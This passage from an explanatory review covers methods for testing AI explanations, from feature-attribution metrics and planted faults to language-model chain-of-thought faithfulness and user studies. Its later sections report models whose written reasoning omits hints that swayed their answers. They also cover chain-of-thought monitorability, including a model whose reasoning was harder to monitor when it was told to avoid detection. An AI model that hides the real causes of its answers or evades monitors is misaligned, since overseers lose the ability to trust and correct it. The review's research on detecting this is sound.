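A more direct test is to alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. For images, a developer might cover the highest-ranked regions one by one and record how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test instead starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. If the explanation is good, the model's confidence should recover quickly.

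Researchers who work on text use two related scores. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its decision on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation names:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the named features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. Suppose a letter names loan length and the checking account as the reasons for a predicted risk of 70%. If replacing both with typical values lowers the risk to 40%, comprehensiveness is 30 points (higher is better). If keeping both and replacing everything else gives a risk of 65%, sufficiency is 5 points (lower is better).

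On tabular data, common methods do better than chance on tests of this type, but sometimes not by much. In their work on equally accurate models, Spieker and colleagues changed each feature by the same amount and compared the ranking of features by effect on the prediction with their ranking by attribution. Random attributions would give a rank correlation of about zero. The average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the features are correlated chemical measurements. Although LIME had given the same main reason for nearly every wine model, its full ranking of the features matched their effects on the predictions only loosely.

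For images, deletion can contradict the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and found that Guided Backpropagation identified the regions that influenced the network's output substantially better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. A developer who relied only on the randomisation test would have discarded Guided Backpropagation.

The main weakness of deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike any the model was trained on, such as a photograph with grey squares over it. Cutting the length of a 15,000-mark loan from 48 months to 6 similarly implies repayments that few applicants would propose. The model's output may change because the input is strange, even if the deleted feature had little to do with the original decision. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep the images closer to real ones, which reduces the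 problem but doesn't remove it. Another method, ROAR, removes the top features from the training data and trains a new model, which has then been trained on the altered inputs but is not the model that made the original decision.

Deleting features one at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. In the model that outputs the larger of two inputs, setting the first input to zero at (0.51, 0.50) lowers the output by only 0.01, because the model then outputs the second input. Setting only the second to zero has no effect. A developer who ran just these two tests would conclude that neither input matters much, although setting both to zero reduces the output to zero. The same can happen in a credit model that penalises applicants for having either of two problems, since an applicant who has both and fixes one still gets the penalty.

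A good result on such tests does not show that the model's decision was right. Pereira and colleagues compared inputs that all their models classified correctly with inputs that all of them misclassified, and concluded that explanation quality did not always follow the models' accuracy. Dataset complexity seemed to matter more.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed maximum sensitivity, also proposed a metric called infidelity, which treats the attributions as a prediction of how the model will respond to changes. Shanklin and colleagues write it as follows:

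$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

A developer draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input and records how far the model's score drops. The attributions $\phi$ predict a drop of $\phi^{\top}I$, the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

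The result depends heavily on the size of the changes. Take the model that outputs the larger input, at (0.51, 0.50), and compare the gradient (1, 0) with the constant explanation (0.5, 0.5):

| Change to the input | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the gradient | Drop predicted by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input lowered by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Second input lowered by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
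| First input lowered to 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.255 |
| Second input lowered to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With only the two small changes, the gradient has an infidelity of exactly zero and scores better than the constant. With only the two large ones, the gradient scores 0.125 and the constant about 0.061, so a metric designed to measure faithfulness gives the better, lower score to an explanation that ignores the model. The best possible explanation for the large changes is about (0.02, 0), which gives almost no importance to either input. A developer who reports infidelity without the distribution of changes omits the information that determines which method scores better. Large changes also produce the same unrealistic inputs as deletion.

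### Planting a fault

All these tests lack a correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can create one by training a model to make a known mistake, and then check whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. For the task of estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they used a pattern of stripes or blurred the background.

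They then confirmed that the fault was there. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images made it switch to the tagged category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every planted signal and category.

Heatmaps from the faulty networks highlighted the tag when it was in the image. On the bone-age task, their structural similarity to an ideal heatmap, which highlights only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. But when they showed tagged images to a sound network, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 with the sound network and 0.71 with the faulty one, so anyone who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have identified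 the wrong network as faulty.

Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, because the available images may not contain the feature involved. On X-rays without a tag, heatmaps from the faulty and sound bone-age networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the methods would not alert anyone to the tag, although by their own scale the three lower figures mean that the heatmaps differed quite a lot. But an auditor usually has no sound network for comparison, and wouldn't know that the difference came from a tag. All the methods struggled with the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

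The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They warned only some participants about possible faults, and each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use. Besides heatmaps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much the network relies on a concept the user names, such as stripes, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

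| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).*

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations did not work for people who didn't know about the fault. That is right if reviewers must approve or block a model, since a median rating of 3 would not block it. But it slightly understates the value of heatmaps and TCAV, which lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 without a warning and left the sound model's at 4. A hospital that investigated any model rated 3 would have gained something from these explanations.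 The training-point rankings lowered both ratings equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective even when the fault is unknown. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. A tag that appears in every image of one category and in no others is easier for a network to learn, and easier for a researcher to check, than a subtle bias spread over several features. Success on a planted tag therefore shows only that a method can reveal that kind of fault. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses such a strong fault is unlikely to find weaker ones of the same type.

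### Why the metrics rank explanations differently

The randomisation and deletion tests disagreed about Guided Backpropagation, and infidelity can disagree with itself when the size of the changes is different. Shanklin and colleagues show that disagreement remains even with a single model, a single input and exact calculations. In their example, a model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, and use the two features with the highest attributions to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

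| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) match the effect of removing each feature alone, so their infidelity is zero. But with only the first and second features present, the model's score is 1, the worst result for sufficiency. Removing the third feature alone lowers the score by 2, and removing the fourth alone lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 19, because the features interact in the model instead of adding separate effects.

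The researchers built this example to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how often they happen in practice. It does rule out the idea that the metrics all measure one quantity imperfectly and would agree if developers calculated them more carefully. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each metric tests a different claim. An attribution can mean that the score will change by a given amount if the feature changes, that the decision depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Calling an attribution "faithful" only means that the claim is accurate, and readers can't tell from a list of numbers which claim is meant.

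On this view, a developer should choose the metric based on what readers will take the explanation to mean. If a refusal letter says "the main reasons were the length of the loan and your checking account", an applicant will probably conclude that the bank might have approved a shorter loan. Comprehensiveness tests that conclusion more closely than sufficiency does, but it removes both factors together, and the applicant may be able to change only one.

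The setting can narrow other choices, such as the reference profile a lender compares the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it, and one method in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Comparing a borderline applicant with a very strong one could emphasise shortcomings that some approved applicants also had.

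This argument helps in choosing a metric, but it also makes metrics easier to abuse. An organisation could run several, report only the one on which its explanations score best, and truthfully call the result a test of faithfulness. The score is informative only if the organisation also states which claim it tested and which comparisons it used, preferably before seeing the results.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

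*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The limit holds whatever metric is used. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

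The theorem concerns people who use attributions to infer how the model would behave on a different input. For "mildly rich" classes of models, without strong additional assumptions about the training algorithm or the data, nobody can conclude that such a person does better than random guessing. The same applies to the practical tasks of advising someone on how to get a different decision and identifying whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

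Suppose two credit models use only the length of the loan. Both predict a 70% risk at 48 months and average 50% over the baseline applicants, so any complete method must attribute 20 points to loan length in both. In one model the risk rises with every additional month, while in the other it peaks at 40 months and then falls. Shortening the loan to 45 months would therefore lower the risk in the first model and raise it in the second, even though the attribution is the same. "Mildly rich" means, roughly, that the class of models is flexible enough to include both shapes.

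Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The SHAP value is still correct, because loan length does account for the 20 points above the average. The theorem also does not imply that attributions always fail in practice. Spieker and colleagues' correlation of 0.63 for house prices is well above chance, and real models are often smoother than the theorem allows for. The theorem rules out a guarantee that rests on the attribution alone. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether a 45-month loan would help can run the model with that loan length.

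*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its core proof assumes only that there are equally accurate models that rank the features differently. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and one credit model relies mainly on income while another, just as accurate, relies mainly on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other. Using the same ranking for both would misdescribe one of them, unless it left income and savings unranked. An organisation whose explanations agree perfectly across such models should check whether those explanations still describe how the models differ.

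### When consistency is a useful first screen

Consistency tests take few resources and don't need a correct explanation for comparison, which is a good reason to run them first. How much a failure means depends on what changed.

Repeated runs give the clearest result. Two runs of SHAP on the same application, with the same model and the same population of baseline applicants, estimate the same numbers. If their attributions are far apart, at least one of them is wrong. A bank can hold back any letter whose main reasons change from run to run, and an auditor can reject a record of explanations that nobody can reproduce. When the attributions are nearly tied and only their order changes, it is better to report the tie. Repeated runs also detect explanations that are random noise generated anew each time, which would pass the weight-randomisation test.

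Comparing explanations after small changes to the input is a weaker test. It is reasonable to want similar heatmaps from two nearly identical medical scans, but a developer should check that the model behaves the same way at both points before discarding an explanation because it changed. Comparing outputs is not enough. A model that outputs the larger of two inputs gives 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but its output depends on the first input in one case and the second in the other. The developer has to change each feature slightly at both points and compare how the model responds.

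Stability under input changes is a poor criterion for choosing between explanation methods, because no method is more stable than one that gives the same explanation for every input. It is also a poor criterion for debugging, because engineers are looking for erratic responses. Passing a stability test also gives outsiders little protection when the developer has a reason to conceal how a model works, because developers can build a model whose explanations look harmless.

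## How are explanations written by language models tested?

Suppose the bank replaces its random forest with a language model that reads the application, decides, and writes the refusal letter. The model now generates both the decision and the explanation. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it may answer first and then write a rationale. A chain of thought can influence the decision because the model generates its answer partly from the text it has already written, while a rationale written afterward cannot. Either can read well regardless of what caused the answer, since developers train language models to write coherent and helpful text.

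Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which models became less accurate when asked to explain their answers. A bank that measured its model's accuracy without having it write explanation letters would need to repeat the measurement once the model writes them.

### Asking again, or in other words

Language models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list of likely ones, so the same application can produce different letters. To test consistency, a developer submits the application several times, each in a new conversation, and compares the decisions and the reasons. Suppose all ten runs end in a refusal. Nine letters give the length of the loan as the main reason, but the second reason is the checking account in six and the credit history in four. The bank could then expect to reproduce the main reason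 but not the second. If some runs end in approval, the developer should compare reasons only among the refusals, because an approval needs different reasons.

The developer then rewords the application without changing any facts and repeats the comparison. Models can react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change the output. If the letters vary no more than they did for identical requests, the wording probably doesn't matter. The bank could get identical letters from identical requests by having the model always choose the most likely word, but a missing comma might still change the letter.

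Written explanations are harder to compare than lists of numbers. "The repayment period is too long" and "48 months exceeds our usual term" give the same reason, but a person or another model has to recognise that. Random variation also affects more elaborate tests. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reports running a set of published tests three times on the same 100 examples. The scores varied widely because the models wrote new explanations each time, so a score from a single run is weak evidence.

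### Changing the input

A developer can also test the explanation by changing items in the application, as in the deletion tests for feature attributions. If the letter gives the 48-month term as a reason for refusal, a 24-month request should have a better chance of approval, unless another problem was enough for a refusal on its own. If changing something the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's telephone, turns the refusal into an approval, the letter has left out something that mattered.

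Parcalabescu and Frank describe an automated version by Atanasova and colleagues (2023), who inserted words into the input. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer changed and the new explanation did not mention the inserted words. The weakness, which Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged, is that an inserted word can shift the model's focus to another part of the input. The explanation might then be right to name that part.

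When a model writes a chain of thought, the developer can alter that reasoning as well. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, added a mistake or replaced it with dots. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the answer had not depended on the reasoning. They also reworded the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged. Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests assume the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. When the model can answer an easy question directly, the reasoning may be accurate but unnecessary.

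### Planting a hint

Testers can avoid some of this ambiguity by supplying a cause for the model's answer themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues that had no bearing on the correct answer. In some prompts a user suggested an answer, and in others the right option in every worked example was (A). According to Parcalabescu and Frank and later researchers, the cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

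Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise such a cue, in which case nobody should expect the model to report it. This is a good reason not to call the omission dishonest, but someone who relies on the chain of thought still can't learn from it what caused the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar experiment on newer reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so greater detail did not indicate a complete explanation.

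Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that included one. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Rates also varied by hint type, with models acknowledging a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time and another type only 35.5% of the time.

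Some of the difference between studies may come from the scoring. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For user suggestions, the methods sometimes agreed barely more than they would by chance. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is probably too large for scoring alone to explain. It is also unclear how many answers changed because of the hints. Any extra sentence can change a model's answer, and reasoning that doesn't mention an irrelevant sentence may still be accurate. Adding a neutral sentence to the same questions would show how often answers change without a hint.

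Another of Young's results matters more for a refused applicant. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers that leave out most of the reasoning would produce the same gap. Under either explanation, an organisation that measures disclosure in the reasoning but sends the applicant only the final answer has tested text the applicant never sees.

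In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because the tests count only cases in which the hint changes the model's answer, and stronger models are swayed by fewer hints. They cite Anthropic's admission, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Hints still changed answers often enough in the models Young tested to give thousands of cases, but none of those models were proprietary, so the rates don't show how often leading proprietary models disclose a hint.

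### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model decides, people should be able to use it to predict the model's other decisions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would behave.

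For the loan model, a developer could prepare ten altered applications and give readers the original application, the refusal and the letter. The readers say which decision the letter implies for each altered application, or that it implies none. Suppose they can infer a decision for eight of them, and the model then makes the inferred decision in five:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{inferred decisions that the model makes}}{\text{all inferred decisions}}=\frac{5}{8}=62.5\%$$

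The two applications for which readers inferred no decision do not count toward precision, since the letter does not cover them. This rewards narrow explanations, because a letter that applies only to near-identical applicants could have perfect precision even if readers learn very little from it. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is higher when the cases whose decisions readers can infer are more varied.

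The result also depends on what readers infer from an explanation. One model's explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and annotators disagreed about whether this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Chen and colleagues told annotators to count an answer only if the explanation logically implied it, using common knowledge to fill gaps, but agreement was still only moderate.

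On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, average precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and rationales, though they had expected chains of thought to do better because the answer comes after the reasoning. For GPT-4, precision was 81.1% with a chain of thought and 83.9% with a rationale. When people rated how plausible the explanations were, their ratings had a correlation of about 0.02 with precision, compared with nearly 0.4 between raters. Choosing the explanations that reviewers rated most plausible would therefore hardly have helped anyone predict these models' answers.

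Precision doesn't show how much of the readers' success is due to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore also measure how well a predictor does without it, and calculate the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If readers who saw the refusal but not the letter would have predicted four of the eight decisions correctly, the letter's normalised gain is:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}=\frac{5/8-4/8}{1-4/8}=25\%$$

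Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If the readers had predicted six correctly without the letter, the gain would be −50%, because the letter would have made their predictions worse. Its precision would still be 5/8.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes/no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained their answers. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers for similar cases. To keep these cases realistic, the researchers took most of them from the same datasets and allowed at most two features to differ. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for all 18 models, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

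Part of the remaining error arose because models sometimes answered the same question differently when asked again. Even someone who knew the most likely answer of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to every question could have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations reached a gain of 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

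The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the effect is small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models, so another capable model could supply roughly nine-tenths of the benefit by giving a sensible reason for the same answer.

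The predictors were language models too, so these gains do not show what an applicant or loan officer would learn. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people as well, before and after they see explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. The method is harder to apply when the output is free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) uses the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that a summary of an article on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how the model will word it.

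### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with each other. The tests don't examine the process that led to the answer. A model could produce answers in one part of its network and explanations in another, and still learn to make the two agree. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

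Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, kept its answer whatever the researchers did to its chain of thought, so it scored 0% on tests that required the answer to change and 100% on the one that required it to stay the same. The researchers' own alternative uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on the same parts of the input for its answer as for its explanation. They concede that, like the existing tests, it measures self-consistency.

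Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested faithfulness metrics by creating cases where they knew the true reason for a model's answer. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is" is faithful only for the first. A good metric should therefore score that explanation higher for the first copy than for the second.

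None of the metrics did better than chance across all the tasks and models. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank, but the experiments had limitations. Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, so metrics that give only a yes or no, which often tie, scored close to zero when chance was 50%. Their main experiments used small models, and they put the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. On one of the four tasks, the models often did not use the false facts.

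Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two newer metrics on explanations by four models. One metric averages three checks:

- whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions based on it
- whether the model's answer changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once important words are missing from the input

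In one test, researchers edit the explanation to support a different answer and give it to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the explanation counts as faithful. A switch shows that the model will follow a written argument, but not that the original explanation caused the original answer.

The two metrics disagreed on about half of the explanations, and Dhaini and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a single metric as the truth about faithfulness. I agree, but the amount of disagreement partly reflects their choice of threshold. In each dataset, they labelled an explanation faithful on the first metric only if its score was in the top quarter. If the second metric passed three-quarters of the explanations, the two would disagree on at least half of them even if both ranked every explanation in the same order.

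Mayne and colleagues base their test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This principle is the best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank, although Mayne and colleagues did not present it as one. For an applicant who wants to know whether a request for a 24-month loan would succeed, an explanation that predicts the answer is valuable even if it doesn't describe the network's internal processes. This does not refute Parcalabescu and Frank's critique, because good predictions are still a match between outputs, but it shows that the match can be worth measuring for its own sake. The critique matters most when a model may behave differently outside the tested cases, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

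### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misconduct, such as a model breaking the rules of a task. This use depends on monitorability, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect the behaviour. Reasoning that omits some causes of an answer can still contain enough warning signs to reveal misconduct. But a monitor can miss misconduct even when the reasoning describes some causes accurately, if it leaves out the one the monitor needs.

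OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it does not show how often Astra conceals anything in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but still called for auditing methods that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning. An organisation that relied on such reasoning as evidence of transparency would have to retest it after every change of model, because a newer, better-behaved model can be harder to monitor.

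## What do user tests and expert ratings of explanations measure?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still confuse its reader. Only a test with people can show whether a loan officer or an applicant understands a refusal letter. But "tested with users" can mean anything from a one-question survey to an experiment in which officers decide on real files, and these support very different claims.

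Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels. Functionally grounded tests involve no human participants. The developer calculates a score, such as the number of reasons in the letter or the stability of the attributions. They consider these tests most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the property being scored helps.

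In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task. Members of the public might choose the better of two letters, or say what the model would predict for a 24-month loan. Recruiting them costs less than hiring loan officers. In an application-grounded test, the system's intended users do the job it is meant for, so loan officers would decide on applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also measure how much explanations written by people help with the same job.

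They did not establish which simplified tasks preserve the important features of the real task. Until someone checks this for a given task, a good result at one level is only a reason to hope for a good result at the next.

### Ratings of clarity, satisfaction and trust

A rating measures how much people agree with a statement such as "I trust this AI", usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A high clarity rating is therefore evidence that people think they understand, but not that they actually do.

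Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each practice case. One group also got useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A second group got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanations.

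In a test without help, people who had read the useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read the empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. Yet people given useful or empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session and to how much the explanations had helped them. But they had already seen their errors in the test, so they may partly have been rating their own results.

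Trust ratings can also change when the system's accuracy does not. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. An organisation could therefore raise trust by switching to more sensible-looking heatmaps without changing the model.

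Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared heatmaps made by people and by machines. They showed 136 people questions about short texts, with answers that were wrong half the time, and asked whether each answer was correct. Some participants saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or another machine method. Others saw words highlighted by people who had answered the questions themselves, but the researchers told everyone that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations.

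On a five-point scale, participants rated the human heatmaps 1.2 points more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients. The human heatmaps showed why a person had chosen an answer, so they could not have described how any model worked. They also did not improve participants' judgements. Participants judged 72% of answers correctly with human heatmaps, 81% with Integrated Gradients and 79% with no heatmap. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the human heatmaps made judgements worse.

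Across the conditions with explanations, people who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (correlation −0.38). The test's design explains at least part of this, because half the AI's answers were wrong and someone who accepted them all would score 50%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same person would have scored 95%, and the correlation might have disappeared or reversed.

### Agreement with experts

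An organisation can instead ask experts whether they agree with an explanation, or have them mark the important parts of the input in advance and measure how much the explanation overlaps with what they marked. High agreement is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. Pafla and colleagues found that machine heatmaps overlapped by only 16% to 24% with the words people had highlighted. The heatmaps may have described the model badly, or the model may have relied on different words than people do.

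Pafla and colleagues admit that, before their study, they judged machine heatmaps as good when the highlighted words were the ones they would have chosen themselves, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. A loan officer who expects long loans to be risky could similarly approve of a refusal letter that cites the loan's length, even if the length was not the reason. Objections are more useful than approval here because they give the bank something specific to investigate.

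### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output on new inputs after seeing explanations, tests understanding more directly. Chen and colleagues' test of language models was a form of counterfactual simulation, in which people see an explanation for one input and predict how the model will respond to a changed version of it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses this test for explanations by language models. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses another version, in which people choose the change themselves and succeed if it changes the model's output.

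People can score well on a forward simulation test without understanding the model. LIME explanations, for example, often include the predicted probability, so people who see the explanation of the case they are predicting can read off the model's output. People can also score well by knowing the subject. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who always gives the correct answer will predict 83% of its outputs.

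Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 students and used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new cases. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the correct answer did not help students predict its output. Students had to answer every question, because letting them skip cases would have favoured explanations that apply to only a few cases.

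Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation. LIME improved people's predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar known case improved their counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These were the only statistically significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one such result would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their estimates were imprecise.

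Students also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both models, but it improved students' predictions of the film-review model by only 1 point. For the income model, the chance of a correct prediction was between 2.6 points lower and 5.3 points higher when students rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, so the researchers found no evidence that ratings predicted students' success.

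Ratings therefore had no clear relationship with performance in this study, while higher ratings went with better performance in the pension study and worse performance in the study of wrong answers. An organisation that knows only that users rated its explanations 4.5 out of 5 cannot tell which of these relationships applies.

A good score on forward simulation shows that people can predict the model's outputs on cases like the ones they saw, if their predictions are scored against the model itself. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes predicting the model from predicting the simplified model that some methods use to generate explanations. A reader could follow an unfaithful explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the real model. Even perfect predictions do not show that people can judge whether the model's decisions are right. A loan officer might know exactly which applicants the model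 will refuse without knowing which of them would have repaid.

### Finding a planted fault

A planted fault gives reviewers something definite to find. If they reject the faulty model and accept a sound one, the explanation has helped them detect that kind of fault under those conditions. The test must include a sound model because reviewers who reject every model will also catch every fault.

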